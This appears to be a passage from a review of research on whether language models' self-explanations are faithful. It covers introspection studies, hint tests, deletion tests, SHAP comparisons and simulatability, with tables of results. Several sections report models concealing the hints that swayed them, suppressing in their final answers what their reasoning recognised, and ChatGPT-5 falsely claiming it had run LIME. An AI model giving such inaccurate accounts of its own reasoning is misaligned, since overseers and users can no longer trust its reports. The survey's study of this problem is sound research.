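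In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what such results mean. They ran a similar test on open models and added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Like Claude, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported an injection in normal trials and often reported one in injection trials. But they also often reported one when only the prompt was strange. Even when they could answer that the prompt was the cause, they couldn't tell the two cases apart. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

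Their paper also re-examines a test in which researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some examples of each group, and ask it to sort new sentences. Models do this well, which other researchers had taken as a sign of introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel trained simple classifiers on the words alone, and these did at least as well as the models. When the three researchers used groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always naming the larger group.

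These problems are serious for the two tests but don't undermine the experiment with Macbeth's condos, which the paper credits with strong controls against guessing from the input. The paper objects instead that the models may be reporting stored facts about themselves rather than monitoring their processing as it happens. It also argues that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states as such. Someone who only wants an accurate explanation could do without this. Stored self-knowledge could describe a model's general tendencies, but it could easily miss whatever was peculiar to one patient's record.

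In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had a model read nine numbered sentences while they added a disturbance to the activations of one of them. The model had to say which sentence was disturbed, so the test didn't depend on yes-or-no answers. They compared its answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to find the disturbed sentence from the model's activations, at different stages in the training of OLMo 3 32B, an open model.

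| Stage of training | Probe correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Nothing in the text indicates which sentence was disturbed, so the released model's 89.6% accuracy must come from its activations. This contradicts the third step of Sarkar's argument, at least for this kind of information. The middle row shows that early in training, a simple classifier could read the information from the activations almost perfectly, but the model's answers didn't reflect it at all. Researchers who find a fact in a model's activations therefore can't assume that the model can report it.

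The task is also very different from explaining a diagnosis. The disturbance was four times as large as a typical activation, and the probe could partly locate it even before training, when the network's weights were random. When the team disturbed a later layer, the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. Rubin and colleagues conclude that finding such an obvious trace is weak evidence about whether models can report the rest of their computation.

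### Accurate reports that bypass the cause

A model's report about itself can be accurate without depending on what it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this problem causal bypassing. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to give age little weight, and the same training teaches it to say so. The statement is true, but if a later update made the chatbot give age a lot of weight, it might still say the same thing.

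Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, used very simple reports to demonstrate the problem. They trained small language models to report the activation of a single neuron, one of the network's nodes. The reports were accurate on new text, but when the team replaced the neuron's activation with a different value, the reports for many neurons, especially in later layers, no longer matched the actual value. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other signals that normally accompany it.

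Also training the models on replaced values fixed most of this problem and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the ability didn't extend to neurons or layers absent from the training. Nobody can yet replace "the reason for the diagnosis" with a different value in the same way, so this remedy isn't available for the explanations doctors would want.

Some evidence from models trained to explain their behaviour is encouraging. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that as training changed a model, its explanations followed its new behaviour, as grounded explanations should, even though the training examples still described the old behaviour. The paper nevertheless recommends checking for a causal link before treating a model's explanation as evidence of how it made a decision.

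### Descriptions of activations by a second model

Researchers can have a second language model describe the target model's activations in words, instead of asking the target to explain itself. Patchscopes inserts an activation from the target into the second model's processing, along with a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the second model to answer questions about a whole layer of the target's activations. These methods start from the target's computation, which seems to avoid Sarkar's objection.

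Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the activations contributed anything to the answers in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They used six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B, LIT answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also got 64% when given only the original text and the question, without any activations. A method can therefore pass these benchmarks without revealing anything about the target's internals.

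The team then trained a target model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games. The second model had never seen the biographies, so it could only answer questions about these people by reading the target's activations. Both methods got every question wrong. In the reverse experiment, the second model had learned about the people and the target hadn't. The second model answered 12% to 50% of the questions correctly, depending on the method and the topic, even though the target didn't have the knowledge it was supposedly describing.

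A language model narrating a SHAP table shows the same weakness when it adds a plausible reason from its own general knowledge, but the problem is harder to catch here because nobody can read the activations to check. The experiments used models with about eight billion weights and mostly factual questions, so larger models might do better. Li and colleagues suggest testing these methods on questions that the two models answer differently, which would expose descriptions that merely repeat the second model's knowledge.

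## Faithfulness: whether self-explanations match what drives the answer

Outside a laboratory, nobody knows the true reasons for a chatbot's answer, so most faithfulness tests build on the idea of changing the input and asking again. If a chatbot says that angina drove its diagnosis, for example, removing angina from the record should change the answer.

### Deletion tests and rank agreement

Two common measures delete inputs and record how the model's estimate changes:

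comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the named inputs)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the named inputs)

As before, f is the model and x is the case. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the inputs it names lowers the estimate. Its sufficiency should be close to zero, because those inputs alone nearly reproduce the estimate. For the toy patient, deleting an input means setting it to its value for the baseline patient, who is younger and has no angina.

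| Inputs named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Angina | 70 − 20 = 50 | 70 − 40 = 30 |
| Age | 70 − 40 = 30 | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| Both | 70 − 10 = 60 | 70 − 70 = 0 |

Naming angina scores better than naming age on both measures. An explanation that names every input always has a sufficiency of zero, so comparisons are fair only between explanations that name the same number of inputs.

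A decision flip is a cruder measure because it shows only whether the label changes. At the clinic's 30% cut-off, the toy patient's label flips only when angina is deleted.

Researchers also compare the explanation's ranking of the inputs with the ranking from an attribution method such as SHAP. A common score is Spearman's rank correlation:

agreement = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [ m(m² − 1) ]

where m is the number of inputs and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of input i. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Unlike deletion, this measures faithfulness only if the attribution is itself faithful.

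### ChatGPT compared with occlusion and LIME

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) made the first direct comparison between a language model's self-explanations and feature attribution. They asked ChatGPT to judge whether each of 100 sentences from film reviews was positive, rate its confidence from 0 to 1, and score the importance of each word. ChatGPT scored the words before answering in one setup and after answering in the other. The researchers then computed occlusion and LIME scores from its stated confidence.

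| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness, words first | Sufficiency, words first | Comprehensiveness, answer first | Sufficiency, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT itself | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

ChatGPT's own scores did about as well as LIME's and took almost no extra computation, whereas LIME needed an average of 183 altered copies of each sentence and about 20 minutes per explanation. But ChatGPT's scores, LIME's and occlusion's differed greatly from one another in which words they rated as important.

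The similar deletion scores may reflect the test more than the explanations. ChatGPT reported its confidence in round numbers that barely changed when words were deleted. It gave 0.9 to a sentence calling a film one of the greatest fantasy-adventure movies ever, and still gave 0.8 when only "One of the , movies ." remained. Deleting a single word left the confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words in the words-first setup and 54.5% in the answer-first setup, so those words had occlusion scores of zero.

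The problem is especially clear in another measure, which correlates each word's score with the change in confidence when that word is deleted. Occlusion scores are defined as exactly that change, so occlusion should do extremely well. It scored 0.00 and −0.02 because so many words had tied scores and the software broke the ties at random. A test that gives near-zero scores to explanations that are correct by its own definition can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones, so "on par with LIME" is weak evidence for self-explanations.

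Huang and colleagues also found that when the prompt included worked examples, ChatGPT tended to copy the score of a common word such as "the" from the example into the new sentence. Asking ChatGPT to explain its answers also made them less accurate. It classified 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave only an answer, 88% when it answered and then scored the words, and 85% when it scored the words first.

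### Hint tests

A hint test adds something to the input instead of deleting it. Suppose a chatbot says that a patient probably doesn't have heart disease. A researcher adds the line "A cardiologist suspects heart disease" to the record, and the chatbot changes its answer to yes. The line evidently made the difference, so the researcher checks whether the explanation mentions it:

faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose explanation admits the hint) / (all answers the hint changed)

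Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 by planting cues such as an expert's suggested answer. The cues swayed language models whose chains of thought never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in those tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. These rates are low, but older models may have been worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned the cue more often than seven models without this training, which rarely did.

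Young ran a larger version on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Hint admitted |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
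| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The second row is the most worrying for medicine because patient records contain many opinions from other doctors, and the models' explanations left out the influence of an expert's opinion almost half the time.

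The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of admitting a hint. The percentages also depend on the judge. A second procedure, which first searched the text for telltale phrases, gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude often judged that their reasoning didn't depend on the professor's opinion.

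Chance could also lower some of the rates. A model unsure between two options may switch when any text is added, and would sometimes switch to the hinted answer by coincidence. Leaving the hint out of the explanation would then not be unfaithful. This matters most for hints that rarely change the answer, such as the one about an earlier conversation, which changed only 11% of answers.

Users may learn less from a model's final answer than they would from its chain of thought. In a rougher count based on keywords, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress what they have recognised. Some of the final answers may have been too short to explain anything, but a doctor who read only the final answer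 still wouldn't learn about the hint.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested the explanations models give when asked about their answers afterwards. The researchers inserted a thought into the model's reasoning, such as "I should avoid Lincoln", which made the model much less likely to give that answer. The models disclosed the inserted reason less often when it was extreme, which is when a user would most want to know about it. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed plausible reasons in 35.3% of cases and extreme ones in 5.1%, while the small Qwen3-8B disclosed them in 14.2% and 1.0%.

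### Incomplete or unfaithful

An explanation can leave out a hint and still be accurate in what it says. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They ran a standard hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and it labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the chains that had failed.

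One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had been doing some work. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with one type of hint. Another test split the hint's influence into two parts, where p is the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

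indirect effect = p(no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

When the hint gave a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero in all three models, so part of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. Similar effects appeared in some tests of two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

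This is good evidence that the reasoning affects the answer. But the reasoning can still omit what shaped it, which is the failure that worries users. A chatbot swayed by the cardiologist's opinion might write a one-sided case for heart disease and then follow it. The text would be a cause of the answer, but the doctor still wouldn't know that the case was built around a colleague's guess. If the doctor knows that the guess was based on another patient's test results, that omission matters more than anything the explanation includes.

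Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples in which the model gave the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For gemma-3-4b and the professor hint, the score reached almost 0.9 with 16 explanations. They take this as a sign that the model often has information about the hint but lacks room to mention it. But the score cannot fall as k grows, and if every explanation had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 of them would also score about 0.9. A doctor normally reads one explanation, so the 13% is the relevant figure. For hints given as data tags or visual marks, sampling more explanations from the small models hardly helped.

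The language model used to detect mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the explanations it flagged actually mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of those that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots test and one other test on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

An explanation can mention a hint and still be unfaithful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that probed models' activations and found that the models had reached an answer early but kept writing reasoning.

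### Comparisons with SHAP on tables

For predictions from tables, researchers can compute SHAP values for the language model itself and compare them with its explanations. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) did this for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which estimated whether borrowers would repay a loan. For two features, it compared the direction of the effect given in each model's explanation with a plot of the model's SHAP values. These mostly matched, except that Gemma-2-9B's explanation treated a high debt-to-income ratio as counting against repayment, while its SHAP values suggested that high ratios raised its estimate of repayment. The study gives no overall agreement score, and two features are too few to support a general conclusion.

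*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by several of the same researchers, covered bankruptcies, loans and the expiry of financial licences. It tested four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 47 numerical features. Each model said whether each feature's impact was positive, neutral or negative. The researchers then checked whether the SHAP values rose or fell with the feature across 250 cases. Random guessing among the three answers would agree about 33% of the time. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 50%, or from 29% to 57% when the prompt also asked for a brief reason. Gemma-2-9B did best and Qwen-2.5-7B did worst.

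This study also compared the language models' SHAP values with those of LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, and found that directions matched for 55% to 60% of features. This comparison does not test self-explanations and shows only that the two kinds of model used the data differently.

The low agreement is real, but the study's design gives several reasons not to read it as a measure of self-knowledge:

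- The prompt asked what impact a feature would have "on the classification task". A model could reasonably answer about companies in general instead of its own predictions.
- "Positive" is ambiguous when the outcome is bankruptcy. High profits are good for a company but lower its risk of bankruptcy, so a model that meant "good" would get the direction wrong. On bankruptcies, Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with its SHAP values for only 3 of 20 features without the request for a reason, well below chance.
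- The models were poor predictors. Llama-3.2-3B ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 53% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. There may have been little consistent behaviour to explain.

The researchers suspect the models were reacting to words such as "cash" and "profit" in the feature names, and suggest replacing the names with neutral labels. A better test would also ask about a specific prediction, as a doctor or loan officer would. Larger models might do better, but neither study included one.

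### SHAP as a yardstick

Even in a perfectly designed comparison, an explanation could disagree with SHAP and still be faithful. Suppose a chatbot that behaves exactly like the toy model explains its 70% estimate by saying, "Mainly the patient's age." Shapley values from the usual baseline give angina 40 points and age 20, so the explanation seems wrong. But age accounts for the whole 30-point difference between this patient and a younger one who also has angina, and the chatbot may have been correctly explaining that difference.

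Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, had Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters write five explanations for each answer. They then measured which words in the question drove the answer and which drove each explanation, and ranked the explanations by how closely the two matched. Rankings based on LIME and on integrated gradients agreed on the best explanation about 20% of the time, and their overlap among the top three was about 0.6. Random rankings of five explanations would give the same figures, though the paper calls this moderate agreement. A self-explanation that one method rates as the most faithful could easily be the least faithful according to the other.

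Admoni and colleagues also trained the models to prefer explanations that matched their answers. On one set of common-sense questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's average rank correlation, measured with LIME, rose from 0.18 to 0.21. The gains carried over to new sets of questions but mostly not to other attribution methods. Even a large gain would be hard to interpret, because the method compares what drives the answer with what drives the explanation and doesn't check what the explanation says. For example, the word "windy" could strongly influence an explanation that never mentions wind.

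Disagreement between a model's explanation and SHAP is still a useful warning, especially about direction. In the toy model, being over 60 raises the estimate with or without angina, so a claim that it lowered the estimate is false whichever younger patient is used for comparison. Rerunning the model with that input changed then shows which direction is correct. Agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness when common sense would give the same answer. In the credit study, all three models' explanations listed debt as counting against repayment, which almost anyone would guess.

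### Deletion tests on newer models

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, used the deletion test again with much stronger models. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the small Llama-3.1-8B made these decisions on ten datasets and scored the importance of each field or word. The researchers deleted increasing shares of the highest-scoring features, from 10% to 90%, and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve. A smaller area is better because it means that accuracy fell sharply once those features were deleted.

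The areas ranged from 0.13 to 0.32 for self-explanations and were consistently below 0.1 for two post hoc methods, CERTA and the LIME-based LEMON. The average gap was smallest for ChatGPT-5 (0.05) and largest for Llama (0.25). Model size may therefore matter, but larger models also give unfaithful self-explanations.

However, the test favours the post hoc methods, because CERTA and LEMON choose features by changing them and measuring the effect on the prediction, and the test measures the effect of deleting features. Huang and colleagues noticed the same advantage for occlusion on decision flips. The result shows that self-explanations are a worse guide to what would change the answer, which is often what users want to know, but not that they are worse in every sense.

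Teofili and colleagues also gathered evidence that doesn't depend on deletion by asking the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually answered that it had run LIME, which it had not, and gave the formula. Several of its replies described the numbers as illustrative. Claude described a rule of thumb and said it hadn't run the full algorithm. Llama named a different method from one record to the next. ChatGPT-5's scores were the most faithful of the three by the deletion test, so a model can pick out important features fairly well while giving a false account of how it did so.

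Self-explanations can also reduce the compute that the reliable methods need. Teofili and colleagues collected the features that a model named under three different prompts and had CERTA or LEMON test only those. The resulting explanations were about as faithful as those from a full search and took one to two orders of magnitude fewer tokens. This seems a sensible use of self-explanations, which take little compute to generate and are often partly right.

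### Whether these tests suit language models

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in a July 2026 position paper that the standard tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and small changes such as a missing comma can alter an answer. A model may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, and so still detect a sentiment after every emotional word has been removed. Deleting words also produces strange text, and a model may respond by refusing to answer or by exploiting accidental patterns.

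These are strong objections to deleting single words once and trusting the result, and several apply to Huang and colleagues' experiment. Better experiments can answer most of them. Researchers can run each version several times to separate a real effect from random variation. They can also make equally large changes to inputs not mentioned in the explanation, to measure how much the answer changes after any edit. In a patient record, they can replace "aged 67" with "aged 55" instead of deleting it, so the record still looks ordinary. Hint tests don't involve deleting text, so the objection about strange text hardly applies to them.

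The point about stored knowledge partly supports the tests. If a chatbot says it diagnosed heart disease because of angina, but gives the same diagnosis when angina is left out, its explanation was misleading about what the answer depended on. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that such a result can be evidence of unfaithfulness. An important exception is when several inputs would each have been enough. A model may still classify a film review containing "superb" and "moving" as positive after either word is deleted, even though both contributed. Comprehensiveness catches some of these cases by deleting all the inputs named in the explanation together.

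Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people act, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one, so their proposal still needs some test of faithfulness. Their suggestion that chatbots should offer arguments for a human to weigh, which is similar to Sarkar's, avoids this need when the claims are about the patient, because a doctor can check those independently. However, a claim such as "I gave little weight to the cardiologist's opinion" can be checked only by experimenting on the model.

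## Simulatability: whether an explanation lets an observer predict the model

Simulatability tests measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's other answers. For example, a doctor who can't see a chatbot's reasons for an answer can still check whether its explanation helps to predict what it will say about the next patient. The tests work for any kind of explanation, so researchers can use them to compare feature attributions with a chatbot's own explanations on the same scale.

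### The protocol

Suppose a chatbot behaves exactly like the toy model and calls any estimate of 30% or more "high risk". An observer, who may be a person or another language model, has to predict its answer for a younger version of the toy patient:

1. The observer reads the original record, the chatbot's answer of "high risk", and a changed record in which the patient is 55.
2. The observer predicts the chatbot's answer to the changed record.
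3. The observer reads the chatbot's explanation of its original answer and predicts again.
4. The researcher runs the chatbot on the changed record. The estimate is 40%, so the correct prediction is "high risk".

An explanation that mentions only age will probably mislead the observer. An observer who reads age's Shapley value as the effect of changing age will expect an estimate of 50%, which is wrong but still gives the right label. If the clinic's cut-off were 45%, the same mistake would give the wrong label, so the test can miss a misreading that matters in other cases.

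Researchers repeat the procedure for many cases and compare the observer's accuracy with and without explanations. An observer who is already right 95% of the time can gain at most five points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations eliminated 30% of the observer's errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives the same score. The score is 1 if the observer predicts perfectly with the explanations, 0 if the explanations don't change accuracy, and negative if they reduce it. When the observer makes few errors without explanations, the denominator is small and the score becomes noisy.

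In a simpler version of the test, called forward simulation, the observer predicts the answer to the same input the explanation is about. A rationale that ends "so the answer is no" then reveals the answer. Sun avoids this by giving the observer only highlighted inputs, which contain no new text. Changing the input also avoids most of the problem for prose explanations, because the observer already knows the original answer in both conditions.

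### Early results with people and with GPT-4

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal used both versions of the test to learn which explanations help people predict a model. Mills, Su and colleagues describe the results for feature attributions as mixed to weak in *ALMANACS* (2023). People who guessed apartment prices from eight visible coefficients showed that even a complete view of a model may not help.

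ALMANACS is an automated test in which GPT-4 is the observer. It consists of yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. For each question, GPT-4 predicts the probability that a small language model will answer yes. Before each prediction, GPT-4 sees ten similar questions with the model's answers. In the explanation conditions, it also sees an explanation of each answer.

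Mills and colleagues deliberately chose questions without an objective answer. If a model is usually right about calculus, an explanation that teaches calculus would help an observer predict the model's answers without revealing anything about the model.

The table gives the average prediction error for two language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The error measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probability equals the actual one.

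| Explanation | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a clearly different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own rationale | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Words with the most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Words with the largest integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No kind of explanation reliably helped. On questions about situational awareness, Vicuna's rationales more than doubled the error, from 0.12 to 0.27.

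GPT-4 could use good explanations. When Mills and colleagues had it predict an artificial model with a simple known formula, a vague but true description of the formula cut its error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. Ten human annotators who made predictions for five of the topics also got no clear overall benefit from the explanations, although rationales and highlighted words did help them with hiring decisions. The problem therefore seems to be mostly with the explanations. But both explained models were small and date from 2023, so their rationales are weak evidence of what current models can write.

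### Attributions and rationales compared directly

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested verbalised attributions and self-explanations in the same way. The models being explained were versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had to answer questions about a Wikipedia passage, or decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. Each of the 1,204 test cases paired two questions about the same passage. The observer was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

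To compute the attributions, the tool MExGen altered parts of the passage and calculated approximate Shapley values for how much each sentence supported the answer. It then did the same for the words in the top sentence. Hong and Roth put the results into words in four ways. Three fixed templates quoted the top sentence, the top word, or both. In the fourth, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same evidence as one fluent sentence. The self-explanations were either short rationales written after the answer or chains of thought written before it.

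The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Rationale after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

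Single words failed because they gave observers too little information. When one of the models correctly named Arthur Woolf as the inventor who patented an engine in 1805, the word-level explanation gave only "Arthur" as the most important token, which nobody could use to predict the answer to another question. Quoting the whole sentence helped much more, and quoting the top three sentences raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. In a patient record, the equivalent of a sentence is probably a whole clinical fact, such as "no chest pain on exertion".

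Fluent rewriting lost most of the benefit of the quoted sentence. For the Woolf question, the rewrite dropped the sentence's other date, 1804, the sort of detail that could have answered a follow-up question. The rewrites averaged about 31 words and the chains of thought 31 to 36, so length isn't the main reason for the loss. A hospital that has a language model polish its attributions may therefore make them more readable but less informative.

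### What the observer learned from the explanations

These gains are hard to interpret because the observer seems not to have seen the passage. The prompts that Hong and Roth reproduce contain the two questions, the model's first answer and sometimes the explanation, but no passage. In one example, GPT-5-mini had to predict how the model would answer when asked the founding date of an "Office of Eastern Medicine". It first guessed that the model would say 1890. After reading in the chain of thought that the passage covers only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The explanation had given it information from the passage, which is the calculus problem that Mills and colleagues tried to avoid.

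Hong and Roth ran two checks that help separate facts about the passage from facts about the model. In the first, they quoted a random sentence instead of MExGen's top one, and the gain for Llama fell from 16.9 points to 4.5, so the choice of sentence mattered. But a sentence that supports one answer may also be more relevant to other questions, whichever model answers them.

In the second check, GPT-5-mini read one model's chain of thought and predicted a different model's answers. A model's own chain of thought always helped most, but the other two models' chains of thought provided 79% to 98% of that gain. Most of what the observer learned was therefore about the task. Giving the observer the passage in both conditions would be a better test, and the gains would probably be much smaller.

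The ranking of explanations also depends on the observer. With GPT-5-mini as the observer, adding the top word to the top sentence roughly halved the gain for Llama, although the explanation contained strictly more information. With DeepSeek-R1, both explanations gained only 3.9 points. The rewritten explanations again gained little, at 0.6 points. However, with those explanations the two observers agreed in only 17% of cases on whether Llama would answer at all, so the exact size of the loss from rewriting is uncertain.

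Chains of thought still did much better when DeepSeek-R1 was the observer, with a gain of 17.9 points. Hong and Roth also trained a smaller model to imitate each explained model, with or without its explanations, and then tested it on new questions without explanations. Training on Llama's chains of thought improved the smaller model's predictions by 15.3 points, and training on Mistral's improved them by 3.3. Training on template attributions had no effect or made the predictions slightly worse.

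### Self-explanations from 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks where the observer sees every fact the model sees. They turned seven tables into short descriptions with yes-or-no questions. The tables covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving a company, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas.

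The changed inputs were other cases from the same table that differed in at most two features. A heart patient, for example, might be paired with another who is older and has a different type of chest pain. Each table provided 1,000 pairs, for a total of 7,000, and five language models served as observers.

Every model's explanations raised prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more helpful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. The gain also varied by topic, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

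No explanation could have made every answer predictable, because the models answer partly at random. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness by running two of the models many times. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored 78%, compared with 36% for its explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100% in both cases.

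Some explanations misled observers. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger and commercial models they list, and in 15% for the small Qwen 3 0.6B. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

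An observer can't tell from the text which explanations are misleading, and the misleading ones don't necessarily concern the most important inputs. On breast cancer, highly misleading explanations were 1.8 times as common when the change to the record involved radiation therapy. Changing the tumour's degree of malignancy had the largest effect on the models' answers but didn't affect how often highly misleading explanations occurred.

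### The advantage over outside explanations

Any sensible argument for an answer might help an observer predict the model, even if a different model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each self-explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family.

| Explained models | Own explanations | Outside explanations |
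|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Self-explanations did better than explanations from outside models in every model family, even when the outside models were stronger. The advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 points, though the margins of error exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have privileged self-knowledge, but results from other experiments conflict with that claim. Their paper is right that self-explanations help observers, but another capable model could supply most of that help, since outside explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit.

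This result suggests that an outsider can explain a language model's prediction almost as well as the model itself can, but it doesn't show that a language model could explain a hospital's risk score as well. Language models have learned from similar text and probably weigh a patient's details in similar ways, so one can guess how another reached its prediction. It would be much harder for a language model to guess that a risk score had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

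### Stronger observers and human ones

Hong and Roth's earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), used yes-or-no questions that depend on general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B answered the questions and explained their answers. GPT-3.5 also served as the weaker observer, and GPT-4.1 was the stronger one.

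Explanations raised the weaker observer's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. Chains of thought did no better than rationales written after the answer, although they did about five times as well or more in the reading exercise. A likely reason is that there was no hidden passage here for a chain of thought to reveal.

The large gains arise mainly because observers could say they couldn't guess, and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong prediction. The table shows one typical condition, in which observers read GPT-4's chains of thought.

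| | GPT-3.5, without | GPT-3.5, with | GPT-4.1, without | GPT-4.1, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to guess | 56.6% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct when guessing | 84.3% | 88.2% | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Correct overall | 47.6% | 80.7% | 66.0% | 80.9% |

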